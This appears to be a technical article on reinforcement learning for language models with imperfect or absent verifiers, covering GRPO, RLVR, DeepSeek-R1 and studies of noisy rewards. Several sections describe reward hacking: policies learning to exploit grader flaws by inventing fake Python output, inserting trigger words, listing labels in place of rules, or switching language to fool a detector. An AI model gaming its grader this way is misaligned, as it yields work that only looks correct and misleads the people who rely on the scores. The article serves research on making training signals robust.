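# Reinforcement learning without verifiers in judgement-heavy domains

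## How a reward trains a model, and what a verifier supplies

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a separate grader scores the attempt, and an update to the model makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Since late 2024, developers of large language models have used this method to train models that reason at length before they answer, and the largest gains have come in mathematics and programming. In those two fields, the grader can be a program called a verifier, which compares a final answer with an answer key or runs submitted code against a set of tests, then returns right or wrong.

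Most professional work has no verifier. A physician's advice, a short story, a lane change in traffic and a research proposal all require a competent person to weigh several considerations, and no quick test can show whether the result is good. Fields that depend on work like this are called judgement-heavy domains. How well reinforcement learning can work in them depends on how the score affects training and which of a verifier's properties are not essential.

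### From a score to a changed model

The model under training is the policy: a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at every point it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. To sample an answer is to draw tokens according to them, so the same prompt yields different answers on different draws. The reward is the number that the grader attaches to a finished answer, and training tries to raise its average. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, write out the simplest version of the update:

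$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a sampled answer, $r$ its reward, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability of that answer, and $J$ the average reward. The term with the logarithm gives the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more probable, and the reward sets how far they move. Nothing in the expression describes a better answer than the ones the policy has produced. This is the main difference from supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to copy answers that somebody has supplied.

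Raw rewards make a clumsy signal. If every answer to a prompt scores between 7 and 9 out of 10, the formula pushes all of them up. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the score one would have expected, and call the remainder the advantage. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the policy's own size to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dispensed with that network and introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in which the baseline comes from the answers themselves. The policy samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, the grader scores them, and each answer's advantage is

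$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's own reward, $\bar{r}$ the mean of the group's rewards, and $s$ their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread.

Suppose a policy samples eight answers to a problem and three are right, so the rewards are three ones and five zeros. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The update makes the three right answers more probable and the five wrong ones less probable. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, roughly twice as large, so the update reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare.

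When the grader scores only the finished answer, every token in it receives the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a mistaken step, training reinforces that step along with the rest, and only repetition over many groups can separate the steps that help from those that don't. Because each reward has the group's mean subtracted and is divided by the group's standard deviation, only comparisons within a group matter. Rewards of 10 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. A grader can also mark every answer two points too low without harming training, but putting two answers to the same prompt in the wrong order does harm it.

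If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The denominator is also zero, so programmers have to handle this case separately. Su and colleagues set all the advantages to zero, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that discards such groups. Because the policy learns only from groups with both right and wrong answers, training needs problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. With groups of sixteen, a policy that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will produce a right answer in only about 15 per cent of its groups. A policy that never solves the problem will learn nothing from it, however good the grader.

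Two restraints keep the policy from changing too abruptly. One limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability. The other is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. According to *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty's original purpose was to stop a policy from over-optimising a learned score. That paper paired GRPO with a learned score, so the algorithm does not need a verifier. It works with any numerical score, and Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers* that it amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

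### Human preferences and verifiable rewards

Before 2024, those numbers usually came from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. A reward model, usually a language model with an extra output for a single number, learns from these comparisons to give the preferred answer the higher score. During training, it scores the policy's answers in place of people, who could not judge them fast enough. Its scores are estimates of what people would prefer, learned from a limited sample of answers.

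Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model used in RLHF with a function that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, and sets the reward to a fixed positive number if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. Its training set held roughly 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, for which a program extracted the final answer and compared it with the key. The other half were instructions with a constraint that code can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. These instructions show a limit of the method, because a reply can have the required number of paragraphs and still be useless.

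The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes RLVR as eliminating the subjectivity of RLHF, which slightly overstates the case. People still have to write the answer key, choose the tests, and leave out the tasks for which neither is possible. RLVR moves this human judgement to before training, where it is easier to check and has to be made only once.

According to the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI's o1 began the wave of reasoning models trained in this way in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the recipe widely available in January 2025, when it released DeepSeek-R1 with its weights and a detailed account of the training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental model, R1-Zero. The company took a base model that had seen a lot of mathematics and code, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and applied GRPO. The rewards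 came entirely from rules, with one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the proper tags. The average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are numbers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The outputs grew longer during training, and the model began to check and revise its own work without having been shown examples of doing so. The score measures only final answers, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound.

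R1-Zero also wrote badly and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added supervised stages and a second round of reinforcement learning, in which rules graded the reasoning tasks and reward models graded the rest. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the preferences by judging each pair four times with the order shuffled, so the process had the form of RLHF with a language model in place of the human judge. DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because it feared that the policy would learn to exploit the reward if trained on it for longer.

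R1 quickly influenced the field. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), a researcher called it "quite influential", and by December the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was describing RLVR as the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a passage that Willison reproduces. *DeepSeek-R1* names hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power as the key to its results. It says that scaling up the method remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, where a dependable reward is hard to build.

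### What a good verifier supplies

A verifier's most obvious advantage is its low cost. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each on 32 questions with 16 answers per question, which comes to about 5.3 million scored answers. A person who needed one minute for each would have to work full time for some 44 years. A program that has an answer key and only needs to compare two numbers can score them all at almost no cost. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that for competition problems and code, people do the hard part of the checking beforehand, when they write the key or the tests, and every later check is then trivial. For several thousand programming problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had a model write candidate tests, discarded those that known correct programs failed, and kept the remaining ones that caught known incorrect programs.

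Exactness matters because GRPO uses each verdict without checking it. If the grader wrongly passes one of the five bad answers in the group of eight above, the group has four ones and four zeros. The mean and standard deviation are then both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The bad answer's advantage rises from −0.77 to +1, so training reinforces a mistake. Each good answer's advantage falls from +1.29 to +1, so training reinforces the good answers less.

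Exact verdicts are available for only some mathematics tasks. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training data because it is hard to tell whether they are correct, and used only problems that end in a number, an expression or an equation. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3 per cent of the reference answers to real mathematics examination questions were single numbers or expressions that a rule could check with relative ease. The share was 45.4 per cent across a wider range of subjects.

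Speed matters separately from cost, because hiring more graders does not make a slow test finish sooner. The policy has to learn from one round of answers before it can produce better ones for the next. R1-Zero went through about 650 rounds of 8,192 answers each. If each verdict had taken a day, and all the verdicts in a round had arrived together, the waiting alone would have lasted nearly two years. DeepSeek had a mild form of this problem in software engineering, where tests took so long to run that the company did not apply reinforcement learning on a large scale, and R1 improved little on its predecessor in that area.

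The last property is resistance to gaming, which is the hardest to establish in advance. The score used in training is a *proxy reward*, and the quality the designer cares about is the *true reward*. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. It can happen without any intent, because if an odd kind of answer happens to score well, the update makes it more common and later rounds reinforce it further. A grader therefore has to score correctly the answers that training eventually produces, which may look nothing like the ones its makers tested it on. DeepSeek said it did not use neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

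Wei argues from a similar list that a task suits reinforcement learning if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions by degree. Most verifiers return only right or wrong and so fail the last condition, but Wei notes that averaging over many examples restores a graded scale. He doesn't name resistance to gaming. His fourth condition comes close, but a verdict can track quality very well on ordinary answers and stop doing so once a policy has trained against it. Wei derives a "verifier's law" from the list: the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His main evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved most of them. He also says that benchmarks without these properties struggle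 to become popular, so the pattern is partly due to selection. Not everyone accepts that verification is the real bottleneck elsewhere.

### Five ways a reward can fall short

A grader can mistakenly reward a bad output (a false positive) or fail to reward a good one (a false negative). What triggers the mistake matters as much for training as which kind it is.

A verifier makes a *random error* when it gives a wrong verdict whose probability depends only on whether the output is right. For example, a machine that marks multiple-choice sheets might misread one in fifty because of dust on its lens. Candidates can't make a misreading in their favour more likely, and a policy can't learn to do so either. As long as good outputs still pass more often than bad ones, the average training update keeps the same direction but is smaller.

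An *exploitable error* is a false positive triggered by a feature of the output that the policy can learn to produce. For example, if an examiner skims and gives full marks to any proof that ends with the words "as required", students can learn to add those words to a wrong proof. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what it has sampled, so the policy must first produce the feature by chance, but each rewarded instance then makes the next more likely. Some regular errors are not exploitable in this sense. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a checker that compares strings of characters and may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". A policy can learn to avoid that error by writing fractions.

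A *misspecified reward* has a criterion that, even when applied without error, is not what the designer wants. Suppose a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, and they learn to hang up on anyone with a difficult problem. A perfect grader using the same criterion would fix an exploitable error, but not a misspecified reward. A careful examiner would reject the bad proof whatever its last words, but the call centre's count is already accurate and the staff still hang up. Even in mathematics, if the designer wants valid reasoning, a reward for matching the final answer is misspecified, because it also rewards flawed steps that happen to end in the right number.

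*Delay* can be a problem even when the designer makes no mistake. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to show whether it does people good. A policy that needed 650 rounds of such results would never finish training. In practice, the designer uses an earlier measure, such as weight lost in the first month, which shortens the delay but risks a misspecified reward.

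Finally, two experienced editors may rank the same two manuscripts in opposite order, each with good reasons. This *disagreement among competent judges* differs from random error because there is no settled answer that either editor got wrong. Adding more readers would average out mistakes caused by tiredness, but it would not remove this kind of disagreement. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts readers' preferences, which are subjective, with mathematics and code, where the answer can be verified. Training still requires one number per output, so someone has to decide how to combine the opinions. With a plain average, a manuscript that half the panel loves and half dislikes gets the same score as one that everybody finds passable, so the policy can't learn which of the two the designer prefers.

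## Mathematics and code with a faulty verifier

Mathematics and code are good domains for studying how wrong rewards affect training, because researchers know the right answers. They can count a verifier's mistakes, or add a chosen amount of error to an exact verifier, and then test the trained policy against the true answers. Gupta and Joshi survey 58 such studies, and their main conclusion is that the number of errors matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce them.

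### How often rules and tests are wrong

Programs that compare a final answer with a key seldom accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from Huang and colleagues in which at least 99 per cent of the mathematics answers that such programs accept are right, but the programs accept only 86 to 93 per cent of right answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35 to 58 per cent of right answers. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 answers that a rule had rejected and found that 38.5 per cent were correct. Most of those correct answers differed from the key in language, formatting or notation.

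The settings of a checker can matter as much as its design. Xin rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. One configuration accepted 95.2 per cent of the rewrites and another only 53.8 per cent. Xin also found a rare false positive, in which one checker accepts a number that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

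Sometimes the answer key is wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reviewed 600 random examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-English questions into database queries. One author proposed corrections and another checked them, and they changed 372 examples (62 per cent).

Unit tests mostly err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. Each test runs a program on one input, so a faulty program passes if no test triggers the fault. When Liu and colleagues gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9 per cent. On a similar set called MBPP, Zhang found that the original tests accepted 15.3 per cent of a model's programs that a larger test suite rejected. Only about half of the disputed programs he inspected were wrong, so the larger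 suite also had errors. Rajan built an automated attacker to search for bad repairs to real software. For 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it found a repair that was known to be incorrect but still passed the tests.

These tendencies have exceptions. Rajan also had a language model write the tests, and 61.9 per cent of them rejected the correct repair. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it tests and who built it, not on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model.

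These rates do not include cases where flawed reasoning led to a correct answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports on 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. The language model Claude judged that 26.28 per cent of the responses with correct answers contained flawed reasoning. This figure is approximate because Claude can misjudge reasoning.

### How much of the signal survives random errors

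Suppose that all of a verifier's errors are random. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $r$ be the reward that the verifier returns. The false-positive rate $a$ is the chance that a wrong answer earns 1, and the false-negative rate $b$ is the chance that a right answer earns 0. A right answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. One line covers both cases:

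$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = a + (1 - a - b)\, r^*$$

Write $J$ for $1 - a - b$ and put this average into the policy-gradient formula:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = a\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] + J\,\mathbb{E}\left[r^*\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right]$$

The first term on the right is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so giving every answer the same bonus $a$ changes nothing on average. The remaining term is the update that an exact verifier would have produced, multiplied by $J$. $J$ is Youden's index, the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass.

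If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The difference, $J$, is 0.7, so the useful part of each update shrinks to 70 per cent of its size under a perfect verifier. If the variance of the rewards stays the same, the random part does not shrink. Averaging over $n$ times as many samples divides the random part by $\sqrt{n}$, so training needs $1/0.7^2$, or about two, times as many samples to restore the original signal-to-noise ratio. These figures are calculated rather than measured. The assumption about variance holds well when half the answers are right, because the variance then falls only from 0.25 to 0.2475. If only one answer in twenty is right, false positives raise the variance from 0.0475 to about 0.117, and training needs roughly five times as many samples.

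Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended the analysis to GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They showed that the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. They then followed $p$, the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, through an idealised training run with learning rate $\eta$:

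$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

As long as the policy gives both right and wrong answers, every factor here except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of training. As Rad and colleagues note, if $J$ is above zero, the probability of a wrong answer falls towards zero, and noise changes only how long that takes.

If $J$ is zero, right and wrong answers pass equally often and training has no direction. This happens with a coin toss, and with a checker that passes everything ($a = 1$, $b = 0$). If $J$ is negative, wrong answers pass more often than right ones. A checker with $a = b = 0.6$, for example, has $J = -0.2$, and training against it makes the policy steadily worse.

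To test the theory, Rad and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on Python problems while randomly corrupting the verdicts. As they had predicted, accuracy on unseen problems rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below. Performance also depended on the type of error. Gupta and Joshi report that at a $J$ of 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with exact rewards.

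The formula suggests why the results differ. Suppose nine answers in ten are wrong and $J$ is 0.3. If all the verifier's errors are false negatives, $\sigma$ is about 0.17 and the gap in advantage is 1.76. If they are all false positives, there are many more of them because most answers are wrong, so $\sigma$ rises to about 0.44 and the gap falls to 0.68. The low scores in both runs also show how much the "rate" can matter in practice. The idealised run reaches full accuracy because it has unlimited time and no KL penalty, whereas the experiment made two passes through the data.

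### Random flips and wrong answer keys

The best-known evidence that models tolerate noise comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random share of the questions, they inverted the verdict on every sampled answer, so right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. Before training, the model scored about 5 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its best score was 75.85 per cent with exact rewards and 72.02 per cent with verdicts inverted on 40 per cent of the questions. At 40 per cent, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.4, so $J$ is 0.2 and still positive. Training failed when they inverted the verdicts on half the questions, which makes $J$ zero.

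Another experiment in the same work makes this result look less impressive. Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and instead gave the model a small reward for each of about 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that", with a penalty for repetition. The best score on MATH-500 was 70.21 per cent, so a reward that contained no information about correctness produced nearly all of the gain. The score declined later in training because the model kept going back over its reasoning until it ran out of room to give an answer. Lv and colleagues infer that Qwen had learned to reason before reinforcement learning began and that training mainly brought this ability out. If so, a fair comparison for the 72.02 per cent is 70.21 rather than 5, and the experiment with the faulty verifier provides little evidence about whether a policy can learn something new from a verifier that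 is wrong so often.

The tolerance also depends on the model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0 on MATH-500 when Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 30 per cent of the questions. $J$ was 0.4 in that run, twice its value in the run where Qwen did well, so by the formula alone, Llama should have done better than Qwen.

How the errors fall within a group may matter too. Lv and colleagues inverted all the verdicts on a question together because they expected flips of single verdicts to do little harm. But Plesner and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, found that single flips did more harm in programming tasks. Flipping 10 per cent of single verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15 per cent of whole groups lowered them by less than 2 points. One possible reason is that when every answer in a group is right, inverting the whole group leaves all the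 rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from it. Flipping a single verdict in such a group of eight gives one good answer an advantage of −2.65.

Wrong answer keys do more consistent damage. Shao and colleagues had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from keys containing only wrong answers, taken from the model's own failed attempts, as from correct keys. Zhu and Kang rechecked these keys with the help of GPT-5 Pro and found that many were right, either because a problem had several valid answers or because a checker had missed an equivalent form. They removed 16.4 per cent of the data, leaving 12,769 problems whose keys were wrong.

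A model trained on these keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on another competition, the AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 at 100 per cent. The trained model also solved fewer problems than the untrained one when each had several attempts, so the training had reduced the range of problems it could solve.

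These errors differ from random flips because a wrong key fails every right answer to its question and passes one particular wrong answer, which makes $J$ negative for that question. The wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, so the policy already tends to give the answers that pass. Zhu and Kang attribute the loss to this, because training reinforces flaws the model already had.

They found a similar effect with human mistakes. Across five models, training on the 600 original BIRD examples gave 5 to 12 per cent lower accuracy than training on the corrected versions. This is closer to the situation in most professional fields, where experts write the reference answers and make more mistakes on harder questions.

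### Errors that the policy can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and exploitable verifier errors on the same task. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. An exact verifier is easy to write for this task, and the researchers planted one error in it at a time. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, at a difficulty where both models started near 20 per cent accuracy. The table gives the percentage of 500 new questions that each model answered correctly after training.

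| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
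| Accepts any output that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors in the verifier lowered Qwen's score slightly and OLMo's by up to 13.5 points. The rule against the LaTeX bracket barely lowered scores, because both models learned to avoid the bracket and then kept learning arithmetic. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only slowed training, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo filled its answers with repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify them.

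The last three errors did much more harm because the policy could earn a reward by causing them. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50. At that point $a$ is close to 1 and $J$ is close to zero. The rewards within most groups are identical, so learning stops, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau.

With "python", accuracy collapsed. The policy learned to write what looked like a Python program, rather than just adding the word to its usual working. It then invented the program's output, and the number it gave was nearly always wrong. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then did the calculation much as before.

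Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity that they call conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of outputs that contain a trigger $t$, and let $A^*(y_i)$ be the advantage that an exact verifier would give to output $y_i$. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

A positive conditional advantage means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average. To test the idea, they trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8 per cent of initial outputs and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The policy trained on it ended up repeating its instructions without answering, and only 2 per cent of its outputs were correct. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage,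 −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9 per cent. The phrase disappeared before the policy could exploit it, and accuracy reached 89 per cent. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage, such as "to the result", led to plateaus.

A low error rate before training therefore offers little protection. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted, by limiting it to one side of the right answer, there were fewer false positives at the start, but the trained models were worse. How reliably the error was triggered mattered more. A "python" error that fired 80 per cent of the time badly delayed training but did not cause a full collapse, and one that fired half the time did almost no harm.

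For the flaw to do harm, the policy must also be able to produce the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty verifier did not harm it. It is therefore hard to call a verifier safe in general, since a flaw that one model never finds may ruin another. The planted triggers are artificial, but Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern with three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

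Policies learn to exploit some naturally occurring verifier errors but not others. In work that Gupta and Joshi cite, Zhang trained a model against MBPP's incomplete tests. The training reward was 8.37 points higher than with better tests, but accuracy on new problems hardly differed, and false positives did not increase over 800 steps. Helff and colleagues used logic puzzles in which the policy had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether its answer labelled the given examples correctly. Their trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead, and one model did so on up to 74 per cent of the hard puzzles. Listing labels works on every puzzle, whereas the gaps in a test suite differ from problem to problem and give the policy no single habit to learn.

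### The dispute over random rewards

A policy should learn nothing if $J$ is zero, but in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with unrelated rewards, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose problems were newer than the model.

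Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, the limit that GRPO puts on each update. They argue that clipping favours what the model already tends to write, even when the rewards are random, and that Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style that resembles computer code, which works well for it in mathematics.

A rival explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, against 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper also reports results on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in any model's training data. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced marginal and unstable gains, and inverted rewards made performance collapse quickly.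 This is the order one would expect from $J$ values of 1, 0 and −1.

Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, that strong models of any family can improve under random rewards. They calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal. They also observed gains in models other than Qwen, and contamination of Qwen's training data cannot explain those gains.

Gupta and Joshi treat the question as open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models. More than one explanation can also be partly true. Memorisation would explain the gap between old and new benchmarks, but not why a random reward brings out the memorised answers. It is less disputed that a Qwen model's gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward is good, unless the experimenters also report the gain from a random reward.

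### Correcting the update

If the error rates are known, it is possible to undo the average effect of random errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do so. Their backward correction solves the equation for the expected reward and replaces each verdict with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

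With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the corrected reward is about 1.29 for a pass and about −0.14 for a fail. A right answer passes 80 per cent of the time and so averages exactly 1, while a wrong answer passes 10 per cent of the time and averages exactly 0. But the correction also widens the spread of rewards, severely so as $J$ approaches zero. GRPO's group calculation removes any such rescaling, so Cai and colleagues apply the correction afterwards.

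Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $b$. It gives each passed answer a weight of $b$ and each failed answer a weight of $b - 1$, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Right answers then average zero, and wrong ones average −0.7, which is $-J$. The update makes wrong answers less probable, and right answers become more probable because the probabilities must sum to one. To estimate $b$ during training, Cai and colleagues take a random sample of the answers that a rule rejected, give them to a small language model, and count how many it accepts.

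Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the experimenters planted false negatives that depended on formatting. With the errors of a real rule-based checker, the two corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The derivation assumes that the error rates are the same for every question, and the method fails when they vary widely. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on data in which half the answer keys were wrong answers from the model itself. Even when given the true noise rate, it did no better than ordinary GRPO. Four other modified algorithms also failed to help, and all of them scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than training on clean data did.

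Another approach is to give less weight to lopsided groups, in which nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail. GRPO reinforces a lone pass so strongly that a single false positive can dominate the update. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) describes S-GRPO, which reduces the weight of these groups based on an assumed noise level, such as 10 or 15 per cent. Learning is slower at first, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.0 across mathematics benchmarks, against 51.5 with GRPO. Like the other corrections, S-GRPO is limited by treating noise as random flips. According to Gupta and Joshi, neither of Cai and colleagues' corrections has been tested against false positives that a policy can exploit, and assuming a fixed error rate seems unlikely to help once the policy itself is raising that rate.

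### Improving the checker

Better checkers have brought modest gains, often smaller than their accuracy would suggest. In the results that Gupta and Joshi collect, Xu and colleagues added a small model called TinyV, which rechecks only answers that a rule has rejected. Adding it gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6 per cent longer. TinyV targets false negatives, and its developers did not report how many false positives it introduces. xVerify, a trained model, is far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker when both grade a fixed set of answers, but it was only 0.8 points better as a source of reward.

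Yan and colleagues found that training with model-based judges left a policy worse than it started when the judges' accuracy was 81 per cent or less, and improved it when their accuracy was 92 per cent or more. A verifier that is itself a language model can also make errors that the policy can exploit (see the section on language models as judges).

The most direct remedy for an exploitable error is to close the loophole. Helff and colleagues replaced their logic checker with one that also tests whether a proposed rule still works after the objects in the puzzle are renamed, and the gap between proxy and true reward almost vanished. Zhang addressed incomplete unit tests by using 16 sampled programs per problem to find the test suites most likely to reward wrong code. Repairing the worst 18 suites removed about half of the false positives.

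Egashira and colleagues tried switching between the faulty verifier and an exact one. Using the exact verifier on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required the exact verifier on every second step, and even then the policy usually kept the trigger, because it learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. A field without an exact verifier would have to use occasional expert judgement instead, and the experiments didn't test how accurate that judgement would need to be.

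### How far the evidence reaches

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters. The evidence does not support any claim that models in general tolerate a certain percentage of errors, given the dispute over random rewards and the collapse of Llama in Lv and colleagues' experiment. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. The distinction between random and exploitable errors has stronger support, from experiments with several models and several kinds of checker, but the exact numbers apply only to the set-ups that produced them.

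In one experiment outside mathematics, Lv and colleagues trained reward models of different quality on HelpSteer3, a collection of open-ended requests with human ratings, and used each to train Qwen-2.5-7B. Reward models that picked the response people preferred in 85 and 75 per cent of pairs gave similar results, with a net advantage of only 4 per cent for the better one. At 65 per cent, the trained policy was clearly worse. GPT-4o compared the final responses on 200 requests, and three graduate students who repeated the comparison broadly agreed with it. The reward models' accuracy figures measure agreement with human raters, so unlike the error rates in mathematics, they don't measure how often the raters were wrong.

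## Rewards from the model's own probabilities and majority votes

Verifiers are hard to build in fields such as law, medicine and history, where a right answer can take many forms, so several research groups have tried to train without one. Some keep a reference answer and base the reward on the probability the policy assigns to it. Others use no reference and reward the policy for being confident or for giving answers to the same question that agree with each other. Training with a reference answer has roughly matched training with a verifier. Training on self-agreement often raises accuracy for a while and then makes it collapse.

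### The probability of a reference answer

A reasoning model's output consists of a reasoning trace $z$ and a final answer $y$. In ordinary RLVR, a verifier compares $y$ with the reference answer $y^*$. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, propose a method called VeriFree, which discards the policy's own answer and puts the reference in its place. The reward for the trace is the probability that the policy gives to the reference at that point:

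$$R(z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

The policy doesn't see the reference while it reasons, so it can earn a high reward only by writing a trace that makes the reference likely. Computing the reference's probability takes one extra pass through the policy and doesn't require a second model.

If only one wording counts as correct, this reward has the same average as an exact-match verifier, which returns 1 when $y = y^*$ and 0 otherwise. For a given trace, the verifier's average verdict is

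$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\, \mathbf{1}[y = y^*] = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

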